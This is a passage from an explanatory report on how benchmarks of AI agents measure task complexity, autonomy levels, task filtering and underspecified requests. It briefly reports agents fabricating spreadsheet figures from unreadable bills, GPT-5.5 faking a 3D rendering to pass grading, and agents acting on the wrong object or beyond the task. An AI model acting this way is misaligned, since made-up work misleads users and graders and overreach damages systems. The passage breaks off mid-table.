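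The grouping method comes from that earlier study. A program compares consecutive screenshots and cuts the recording wherever the picture changes sharply, such as when the user switches from a browser to a code editor. This produces too many pieces, since even zooming in on a page can cause a cut, so a language model merges neighboring pieces that belong together. For example, adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders become a single step of formatting a sheet. The model then writes a goal for each step and groups the steps under broader and broader goals up to the whole task, forming a tree with the finest steps at the bottom.

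The complexity of any point v in the tree is the number of finest steps under it:

complexity(v) = |G ∩ Desc(v)|

Here G is the set of finest steps and Desc(v) is everything below v. A finest step has a complexity of 1. If a recording of the expense check splits into finding the policy (two finest steps), checking the transactions (three) and saving the result (one), the whole task has a complexity of 6. The first two branches also count as tasks, with complexities of 2 and 3, so a single recording supplies data at several levels. In Wang and colleagues' published examples, opening a section of an online dictionary is at level 1, creating and checking a PDF form with calculated tax credits is at level 12, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm, a way of training a program by reward, is at level 14.

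### From steps to a level of autonomy

With every task assigned to a level, Wang and colleagues calculate an agent's success rate at each level k:

SR(k) = number of successful tasks at level k ÷ number of tasks at level k

They then define the agent's autonomy as the highest level at which it reaches a success rate H, which the user chooses:

Autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

A user who wants 80% reliability should split up any task above the agent's level. In the paper's example, the user would ask the agent for one loop of the learning algorithm instead of the whole program. Splitting works best if someone checks each piece, because an agent that succeeds at each of 14 pieces 95% of the time, independently, gets all 14 right only about half the time.

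The formula can also overstate what an agent can do. Here are invented results for one agent, with H set at 80%:

| Level k | Tasks | Successes | SR(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| 2 | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| 4 | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 6 | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The agent's autonomy is 5 because it just reaches 80% at that level, even though it fails more than a third of the tasks at level 4. An autonomy of 5 therefore doesn't mean the agent is reliable on all tasks of up to five steps. If the agent also had to reach 80% at every lower level, its autonomy would be 3.

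The result at level 5 is also based on only ten tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Wang and colleagues write that the agent has to exceed the threshold "with statistical confidence", but their formula doesn't require this. If the lower end of the interval had to reach 80%, this agent's autonomy would be 2. The same data therefore support an autonomy of 5, 3 or 2.

Irregular results like these are plausible because Wang and colleagues report that agents have trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. Success therefore does not always fall steadily as the number of steps rises.

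### How well the step count holds up

Wang and colleagues tested their levels by giving a language model descriptions of two tasks from adjacent levels and asking whether the higher-level one was more complex. A task counted as more complex if a person planning it would expect more steps. The model's answers matched the ordering in 82.6% of comparisons. If guessing would give about 50%, the levels contain some information about complexity.

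From this they conclude that tasks on the same level are about equally complex. That doesn't follow, because levels can be in the right order on average and still contain very different tasks. Their own examples suggest that these levels do. Writing functions to load and prepare three datasets is at level 4, while an "attempt to find" some instructions in a README file (the introductory document that comes with software) is at level 8. Most programmers would expect the search to take fewer steps. The word "attempt" suggests that the agent looked in several places without success, and that each try added to the count.

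Agents' behavior can also make a task's level look too low. When an agent gives up early, the recording is short, so a hard task is counted as a simple task that the agent failed. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, some agents got stuck looking for files at the start of data analysis and administrative tasks and never reached the actual work. Cases like these could partly explain why agents appear weak on "simple" tasks that involve finding information.

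A language model also decides whether each step succeeded, as part of the same procedure that identifies the steps. The formula does not use the benchmark's own grader. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* describes an agent that could not read images of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet. In such cases, according to the study, the description of the workflow step often just repeats the instruction, such as extracting data from the receipts. A model that relies on that description could easily record the step as a success.

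The study's quality checks would not reliably catch this. A language model judged whether the actions in each step matched its stated goal, and they did in 92.8% of steps for people and 95.6% for agents. But the model was instructed to accept any step that attempted to make progress toward the goal, and also to accept steps with no recorded actions. People who reviewed the model's verdicts showed substantial agreement with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These results support the labels as descriptions of what an agent was trying to do, but they are not enough to support a success rate.

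A shortage of long tasks also limits the autonomy levels that agents can reach. Wang and colleagues found few or no tasks with more than six steps in most domains outside computing, business and office work. If the longest legal task has six steps, no agent can have an autonomy of 7 in law, however capable it is. A low level in such a domain may reflect the benchmarks' short tasks more than the agents' ability. In software, where longer tasks exist, success drops sharply as the number of steps grows.

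### One task, several procedures

This would matter less if everyone did a given task in roughly the same steps. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* compared the steps that people and agents took in 16 tasks, including a version of the expense check. Three freelancers and four agents did each task, which gave 48 human and 64 agent recordings. A language model matched the steps of one recording to those of another, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

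People and agents worked in broadly similar ways. In the main text, 83.0% of their steps match, almost always in the same order. An appendix table gives 74.6% for all human–agent pairs and 84.4% for pairs in which the agent finished and the person worked without AI, so the main-text figure seems to describe the more favorable cases. Pairs of people matched on 83.5% of steps. People and agents matched most in engineering (90.0%) and least in design (72.1%), where people browsed templates and moved elements around on a canvas while agents wrote code for a web page.

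The similarity falls sharply one level further down the tree, where agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote programs and 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. For the expense check, a clerk might open receipts one by one, while an agent writes a script that can sort 40 transactions or 600 equally easily. Wang and colleagues count the finest steps, where the two procedures differ most, so the same task could be placed at different levels depending on whose recording they use.

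Agents also work differently from people when both have the same tools. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built tasks from recordings that software developers had made of their own command-line sessions. The agents often found other valid solutions, and the median overlap between their commands and the developer's was 21.4%.

Beckmann and Goode, drawing on Wood, would object to the step count in principle. They consider it circular to define a task by the behavior people typically show when they do it, rather than by the behavior it requires. The step count has this problem because a task counts as complex if agents took many steps to do it. Wood's count includes only the acts that the task requires.

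Observation is useful, however, because in open-ended work nobody can list the required acts in advance, as Goh and Pentland point out. They followed a team developing a video game, where many of the 2,428 tasks they analyzed emerged during the project. They combine the observed actions into a network and count the paths through it. If a worker faces three choices in a row with two options each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, although any single recording shows only one. They also treat the same action by different people as different, so a task becomes more complex when several people could do each part. Pooling recordings from many people and agents in this way would make the measure depend less on one worker's habits.

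### Human time as an alternative

A simpler measure of a task is how long it takes a person. Wang and colleagues reject it because it depends on the person's ability as well as the demands of the task. An experienced bookkeeper may check 40 transactions in 15 minutes, while a trainee may take an hour to check the same 40. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to their own measure, which depends on the agent as well as the task. Human time at least stays the same when a tester switches agents.

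The best-known use of human time is by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, usually about four times per task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks this didn't produce a usable figure, so METR used an expert's instead. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results on all tasks, assuming that success falls as tasks get longer. Unlike with the autonomy formula, a lucky result at one length therefore can't determine the answer.

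Measuring tasks by how long humans take also has problems. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tries to predict human times from AI results, notes that METR's annotators knew the field but had no context specific to the task. Employees who already know their company's ledger and policies would probably be faster. Every new benchmark also needs its own study with human participants, which is expensive.

How long a task takes people predicts agents' success well over a wide range of times. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) grouped 753 tasks by how long experts needed, from under six seconds to an hour, and found that success fell with each longer group for agents of all four sizes tested. The relationship can disappear within narrower ranges. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.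 Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tasks that are quick for people can also be hard for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, agents found 76.3% of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours hard, but also 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour, because these required a lot of looking at the screen and interacting with it. Someone who chose office tasks for an agent by how quickly a person could do them would therefore often pick hard ones.

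### Asking people who do the work

The most direct way to validate any of these counts would be to compare it with the judgment of people who do the job. Bookkeepers could rank a set of expense tasks by how demanding they are, without seeing the counts or the agents' scores. The set should include pairs like the two ledger tasks above, which have equal breadth but differ in size and in how their parts depend on each other. If bookkeepers consistently rank one far above the other, breadth alone doesn't capture how demanding a task is, and a researcher could test whether adding the number of cues or links brings the count-based ranking closer to theirs.

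Researchers can collect such ratings on a large scale. *Future of Work with AI Agents* surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, along with 52 AI experts, about 844 tasks. The questions covered automation and human involvement, not complexity. On 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered technically necessary. This compares a preference with a technical judgment, but the gap is still a reason to ask workers directly rather than have AI experts or a language model answer for them.

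Step counts would also have to be similar when different workers do the same task. A first check could use the recordings for *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, in which three people and four agents did each of the 16 tasks. If the seven counts for the expense check differ from each other as much as they differ from the counts for designing a logo, the number of steps depends more on the worker than on the task.

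## Where benchmark tasks come from and what is filtered out

Domains, skills and steps can only describe the tasks that end up in a benchmark. Developers discard a lot of work before that point. They need work that an agent can do on a computer, that makes sense without the rest of the company around it, that they are allowed to share, that someone can score, and that current models don't already do perfectly. Each requirement acts as a filter and removes a recognizable kind of work. The clerk's expense check could lose these parts:

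| Filter | Work it removes | Example from the expense check |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Physical and face-to-face work | Going through a drawer of paper receipts |
| Self-contained | Work that depends on colleagues or unwritten knowledge | Asking the purchaser what a dinner was for |
| Shareable | Work with personal data or proprietary software | Using the real ledger, with employees' names in it |
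| Gradable | Work with no agreed answer, or whose results appear late | Deciding whether an unusual expense was reasonable |
| Hard for current models | Routine work | Coding the ordinary train tickets |

### How developers choose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues limited GDPval to occupations whose work is at least 60% digital. To calculate that share, they had the model GPT-4o label each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, and weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. GDPval therefore excludes less digital occupations entirely, and it also leaves out the non-digital work in the occupations it covers, which can be up to 40% of the weighted total. The experts who wrote the tasks had 14 years' experience on average, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours.

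Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a platform for freelancers, and ruled out 21. They then bought 550 past projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each. The final benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories, including some from outside Upwork. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and these times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

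That match is good evidence that the projects are realistic in length. It is weaker evidence that the mix of projects is realistic, since 41 of the 64 categories are missing. Every project also ended in a deliverable good enough to serve as the standard. Freelancers probably didn't offer projects that a client rejected or redefined halfway through.

Benchmarks built from real jobs can also differ in the kind of work they sample. *UpBench* (2025) contains 322 real Upwork jobs, but its developers chose only simple, well-defined projects. Readers can infer little about performance on one of these two benchmarks from a score on the other, though both use jobs from Upwork.

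*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selects work that people want to hand over. It uses the survey of 1,500 workers from *Future of Work with AI Agents* and keeps duties that workers rated above 3 out of 5 for how much they wanted them automated. The benchmark has 130 tasks in 35 occupations. Reporters, for example, most want to delegate checking facts against reference materials. In the JobBench task based on this duty, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with government guidance and finds the communities at risk. In a GDPval task for reporters, by contrast, the agent is given the sources and has to produce an edited article. JobBench's selection is a sensible way to test whether agents can help people with their work, but a high score wouldn't show that an agent can do the parts of a job that people prefer to keep.

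For *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields. By the same classification, GDPval covers 16 of those fields and Remote Labor Index covers 14. Sun and colleagues drew up the list of fields themselves, after excluding sectors whose main work isn't digital, so covering all 55 doesn't mean covering the whole economy. Some fields also have few tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current public version, lists 122 tasks. Two are legal, and one of those involves calculating legal fees from a billing register.

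### Work that stands on its own

GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. Each task is a single request that contains its full context. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required interaction with people.

A third benchmark includes some of the context that surrounds a task in real work. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 client projects for five to ten days each. They took roles such as partner and analyst, and one expert in each team played the customer. They sent messages, did research and wrote the deliverables, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent has to solve with those files. The agent can read the team's messages, but it gets only a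 single prompt and can't ask anyone questions.

Vidgen and colleagues also surveyed 227 professionals in these fields about how they spent their time. Core activities took up 47% of it, and the rest went to learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. The researchers based the tasks on descriptions of the core activities, so even a perfect sample of core work would leave out about half of the working week. Some of that half is unproductive time, which an agent would not need to reproduce.

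### Work that someone can grade

Some work would pass every other filter but is left out because it is hard to grade. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search engine optimization because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming because evaluators can't easily judge it on a web page. Evaluators must be able to see or hear the output. As a result, the benchmark leans toward multimedia work, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The benchmark's public projects include a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain".

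Sun and colleagues wanted programs rather than people to do most of the grading, which sets a stricter requirement for tasks. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because it has no objectively checkable target. Their example of a good task is to reproduce an existing role-playing game in a particular program, so that code can compare the maps and characters with the original. The second task may well take as long as the first, but it leaves out the designer's work of deciding what the game should be.

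The need for gradable answers can also make tasks unusually hard. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) asks agents for figures from scanned financial records. Its developers built each of the 70 tasks on a table cell that the page's totals can confirm. This favors faint, hard-to-read figures, because the developers can check them against the totals.

Leaving more of the grading to AI judges would let benchmarks include a wider range of work, but the scores might be wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for Remote Labor Index that its developers had calibrated on older models. It was much too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D model.

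### Tasks selected by how models perform

A benchmark can't rank models that all score 100%, so developers often try out tasks on current models. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could run drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them based on the results. Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from real work.

Keeping only the tasks that an agent fails lowers its score even if they are no harder than the rest. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 candidate tasks, and a developer keeps the 50 or so that it fails. Its score on those attempts is 0%, but if it tries the same tasks again, it will pass about half of them without having improved.

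The first APEX-Agents results loosely fit this pattern. The three models available to the task writers scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the writers did not use, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. But Grok 4, which they also did not use, scored 15.2%, and GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, so the difference may have nothing to do with the selection. *TreasuryQA Bench* has more direct evidence that tasks one model fails are also harder for others. Its developers tried the draft tasks on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the agents they later tested solved fewer of the tasks that Sonnet had answered wrongly.

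JobBench filters in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues ran different agents on each candidate task several times and kept the task only if the runs together satisfied more than 90% of its rubrics. This is a good check that the rubrics are achievable, but it also removes work that is entirely beyond current agents, which a company would most want to know about before handing over a job. In the finished benchmark, the runs together passed 95.4% of the rubrics, while the best single agent scored 45.9%, so most of the rubrics an agent missed were satisfied in another run.

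### A simulation built from a real attempt

In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) tried to include the people and setbacks that other benchmarks leave out. In October 2026 they had the model GPT-6.1 Sol manage two paid workers in Cairo over chat. The model had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it built two. The shops and workers caused delays, but the model's decisions did more damage. For example, it bought only one of the five suitable stands in a shop and never got the others.

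Ahmed and Khalil used the chats to build a simulation of the first two shifts, in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the traffic. An early version was too easy. An agent had lamps made by taping light strips inside cardboard tubes, and this untested design worked every time. The researchers therefore made setbacks happen at the rates they had counted in Cairo.

They then compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The 90% intervals overlapped for six of eight kinds of setback. The exceptions were long car rides and first requests for an item in a shop, which both went wrong more often in the simulation than in reality. The check is useful, but some of the real rates are based on only two to six cases, so their intervals are wide and overlap easily. For example, technicians in Cairo missed a promised time in 3 of 5 real cases, which gives an interval of 27% to 85%.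 Overlap can also hide mistakes. In the simulation, all six missed times came from one shop that withdrew its offer, while the technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises.

GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.0 lamp per simulated trial, and 9.2 when it had a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.2 without the hint and 4.6 with it. Both often repeated the original mistakes, such as giving up the search for parts too early. Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that this resemblance is partly due to the simulation's design, which makes stands scarce.

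They also prove a limit on how far a simulated score can be from the real one:

|expected real score − expected simulated score| ≤ R × (sum over all steps of the expected simulation error at that step)

Here R is the highest possible score, and errors count only in situations that the agent would reach in the real task. A simulation based on one model's attempt should therefore work best for agents that behave like that model. Opus more often dealt with businesses that the real workers had never visited, so Ahmed and Khalil had to make up the details of those businesses. They did not estimate the errors, so the formula does not give a figure for the gap. They also acknowledge that there is no evidence yet on whether an agent that does well in the simulation would do well with real people.

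### Current scores and what they would mean

Agents have improved quickly on most of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score at publication | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
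| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
| JobBench | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) | no later result |

The rows measure different things. For GDPval and Remote Labor Index, the score is the share of tasks on which human judges found the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. For APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, it is the share of tasks that the agent completed in full, and for JobBench it is the average share of rubric points. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter, gives Fable 5's score on Remote Labor Index as 16.1%.)

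Changes within a row also have several causes. The first agents on Remote Labor Index had one hour per project, while the latest had up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticize their work. The latest APEX-Agents score, from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, is for a revised version with 240 tasks. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) say they selected and edited these tasks so that each has one correct, well-specified answer, and that this raised scores. They also stopped giving credit to agents that offered several answers in case one was right.

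A benchmark's choice of tasks can noticeably affect an agent's score. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the 147 public tasks in the benchmark's first version and 43.4% of the 122 tasks in the next, running in the same software at the same effort setting both times.

Brand and Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, compared GDPval, Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents in February 2026, when the top scores were 74%, 4% and 30%. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But they think even very high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole jobs, because every task starts with a finished prompt and ends with one set of outputs, with no discussion of goals and no feedback. Someone still has to decide what needs doing, write the request and check the result. Brand and Burnham therefore expect workers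 to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and verifying, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

Brand and Burnham infer their view from how the tasks work rather than from observing workplaces. The higher scores since February don't refute it, because agents have improved at tasks that still arrive as finished requests. A test of their view would have to include the delegating, for example by giving an agent a clerk's inbox for a month and letting it find the work.

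### How much a filter can shift a score

Suppose a clerk has two kinds of task. Of every 100 tasks, 60 are coding transactions, which a program can grade, and 40 are settling disputed expenses with colleagues, which it can't. Success on the whole job is then

whole-job success = g × s + (1 − g) × u

where g is the gradable share of the tasks, s is the success rate on gradable tasks and u is the success rate on the others.

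If a job is 60% coding and 40% disputes, a benchmark that filters out the disputes can rank two agents in the wrong order. Agent A succeeds at 90% of the coding and 30% of the disputes, so it scores 90% on the benchmark but succeeds at only 66% of the whole job (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). Agent B succeeds at 80% of the coding and 70% of the disputes, so it scores 80% on the benchmark and succeeds at 76% of the job.

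Someone who sees only Agent A's 90% can't calculate the 66%, because the benchmark contains no information about u. They can only tell that the true figure is between 54%, if the agent fails every dispute, and 94%, if it settles them all. The range is as wide as the share of the job the benchmark leaves out.

A second filter can lower the score. Suppose 40 of the 60 coding tasks are routine and 20 are hard, and Agent A solves all the routine ones and 14 of the hard ones. Its score is 54 out of 60, or 90%, as before. If the developer drops the routine tasks to make the benchmark more challenging, the score falls to 70%. This is close to the true 66% only because two unrelated errors nearly cancel.

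### New tasks in the style of GDPval

Another question is whether a score holds up on new tasks that pass the same filters. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, had experts write 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval and compared models' results on these with their results on 213 of the 220 public ones. Scores fell for every model that it lists. Here are five models from an earlier version of Mercor's results and two from November 2026:

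| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (November) | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (November) | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 |

(These figures aren't comparable with GDPval's original scores. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, they are average grades from an AI judge, not the share of tasks on which human experts preferred or accepted the agent's work.)

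One explanation is that the models have trained on the public tasks or on similar ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports the same problem with that public programming benchmark, where gains increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. Fable 5's results also support this explanation, because it had the lowest public score of the first five models and the highest score on the new tasks. If the new tasks were only harder, the models should have stayed in roughly the same order.

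The other explanation is that Mercor's experts wrote harder tasks. Mercor also extended Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, and scores are higher on the new questions than on the public ones. Opus 5, for example, scores 61.0% on the new questions and 52.0% on the public ones. Training on the public questions can't explain a higher score on the new ones, so the new ones must be easier for it. The new GDPval tasks could be harder than the originals by a similar margin.

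Both explanations are probably partly right, and Mercor's figures don't separate them. Two further tests would help. Professionals could do a sample of both sets, to see whether the new tasks are harder for people too. Mercor could also run models that finished training before OpenAI released the public tasks in 2025. If those models drop just as much, exposure to the tasks can't be the main cause. (Mercor also sells expert-written tasks as training data, so it benefits if customers conclude that the public ones are not enough.)

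The public tasks also now measure little of the improvement in newer models. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the score rose by 2.7 points on the public tasks and 12.9 points on the new ones.

### Why developers filter

Without filters, developers could not repeat a test or compare two agents fairly. Vidgen and colleagues turned off web search so that every agent had the same information. GDPval allows web search, and Brand and Burnham found that the web sources for two of its public tasks are no longer accessible. About 5% of the public tasks also assume a date that has since passed. One requires an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a newer model can look up what happened.

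Memphis is the least filtered of these benchmarks, but its trials are slow and its results vary a lot by chance. The real attempt in Cairo took five days and produced a single result that nobody can reproduce under the same conditions. In the simulation, a trial still takes GPT-6.1 Sol 4 to 10 hours. When Ahmed and Khalil ran Opus without the hint three times in each of five versions of the city, differences between runs in the same version accounted for 88% of the variation in its results. A developer who wants to know whether one model is slightly better than another will learn more from a few hundred narrow tasks.

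That is a good reason to filter, but the remaining tasks are still only part of the job. Developers can easily show what is missing by publishing what each filter removed, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they reported that 64 categories became 43 and then 23. If developers also estimated how much of the work each excluded category represents, readers could estimate g and work out how wide the range around a score should be.

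## Information given to the agent before it starts

Even when work passes all these filters, developers usually make it easier by writing down what the agent needs to know. They state the goal, name the input files and specify the output format, so the agent doesn't have to work out what someone wants or where things are. This is the most common way to simplify a benchmark task.

Patwardhan and colleagues reproduce a typical GDPval prompt on a conference poster. The agent plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii and has to write a standard procedure for reserving the houses where new and prospective members stay. It is told what the reservations are for, which document has the steps and which has the screenshots, and that the result should be a branded PDF suitable for print and screen. Because the steps are already written down, much of the remaining work is arranging them clearly.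 A real concierge might first have to find out the steps by making a few reservations or asking whoever usually makes them.

Some real requests are this complete. The professionals who graded GDPval rated 89% of the public tasks' prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. But the prompts had gone through several rounds of review, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that figuring out the context of a task and what to work on often takes effort in real life.

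### What a request can leave out

A request is underspecified if it lacks information the worker needs to produce what the requester wants. What the worker should do depends on where that information is. Suppose a manager asks a bookkeeping clerk to check last month's expense categories, with no further instructions. The expense policy is on the shared drive, so the clerk should look for it. Only the person who claimed a dinner knows which project it was for, so the clerk should ask them. The drive also contains last year's policy and another department's ledger, which the clerk should ignore.

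An agent given a short prompt can fail by asking for a policy it could have opened, guessing details about a dinner, or applying last year's rules. A single score for short prompts doesn't show which of these happened.

### GDPval with shorter prompts

To test how much the extra information helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, on average. They removed directions to specific data within the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. Human experts graded GPT-5's work as worse with the shorter prompts than with the full ones, and the model particularly struggled to figure out the context.

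The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart. The experiment covered only one model and used an earlier version of the public tasks, so it doesn't show how far GDPval's published scores would fall.

The three deletions also differ in how fair they are to the agent. An agent can search a reference file for the right data, and an experienced professional wouldn't normally need advice on the approach. But if the requester wants a particular format, the agent may have no way to find out what it is. Graders who compare its work with a professional's version in that format may prefer the professional's because of the format alone, so part of the drop could come from a less fair comparison.

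### Removing goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the kinds of missing information. It adapts 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reviewing a packet of expenses, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a fully specified version and six variants in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing, for a total of 336 versions. The goal is the result the requester wants, the context includes the right inputs and sources, and the constraints are limits on what the agent may do or open.

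Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its input. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task and follows the constraints, both judged against the original, complete specification.

| Version | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
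| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Success fell by 43 to 77 percentage points, but the two largest drops are the least informative about ordinary requests. In one fully specified task, the agent must count the lines in a text file and submit the number. The version with no goal names the file and lists what the agent must not open, but contains no request. The sensible response is to ask what the user wants, but nobody answered questions in this experiment, so an agent that asked and waited did not succeed. Huang and colleagues accept that waiting can be the right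 choice.

When the constraints were missing, agents broke rules they had not been given. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full instructions forbid opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions include warnings that these contain private data and credentials. The variant omits both the rule and the warnings, and its instructions say to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice fails, so the 0% in the table is mostly a result of how the task is scored.

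The versions with unclear context are closer to what an office worker might receive. In one, the agent still has to prepare a sales report that follows company policy, but the request no longer identifies the authoritative source. Agents used 55% to 69% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on these versions than on full versions and succeeded far less often. The grader may also cause some of these failures, because it checks for certain steps as well as the right output. One agent failed a directory-permissions task with unclear context because it never made the validation call that the original workflow prescribes.

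The models ranked differently when they didn't have full instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84% of the fully specified runs and GLM-5.3 in 69%, but across the six variants GLM-5.3 averaged 23.7% and Sol 17.0%. GLM-5.3 also did better on the more realistic variants with ambiguous context, where it succeeded at least once in three attempts 51% of the time, compared with 30% for Sol. A company that plans to give an agent brief requests could therefore choose the wrong model if it relies on a ranking from fully specified tasks.

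### When the agent can't tell which object is meant

A wrong guess can do more harm than an unfinished task. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench from 69 families of routine software operations, such as deleting a stale branch of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 wordings of one request, which vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and how far-reaching a mistake would be. The environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32.

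Agents acted in most runs, and more than half of the time when they acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. (The paper's abstract presents this as a share of all runs. Counting the runs in which agents did nothing, the share is between 27% and 46%, depending on the agent.)

Agents performed worst when the target was unclear. About two thirds of their actions were correct and stayed within bounds when the request named one exact object, compared with fewer than one in ten when several objects fitted the description. Vague wording about the action mattered less, and agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

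The bookkeeping equivalent would be a request to fix the category of "last week's dinner" when the ledger has three dinners from that week. Nothing in the files shows which one the manager meant, so an agent that changes the most likely one may leave two entries wrong instead of one.

### Letting agents ask

An agent that notices missing information can ask for it if the test provides someone to answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave agents a tool to question a simulated user.

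A language model first split each instruction into pieces and rated how badly the agent needs each piece and how easily it could guess it. Both ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combine into a priority for removal:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the expense check, the month to review might have a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, for a priority of 1. The name of the policy file might also have a criticality of 1, but an agent can probably find the file by searching, so a guessability of 0.5 would give it a priority of 0.5.

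Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the shortened tasks and sorted the tasks into those where agents always failed, those where results varied, and those where agents reliably filled in the missing part. They discarded any that had become a different, valid task. For example, deleting the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users.

These are the results for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, as the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in three attempts:

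| Model | Full instructions | One piece removed | One removed, can ask | Two pieces removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
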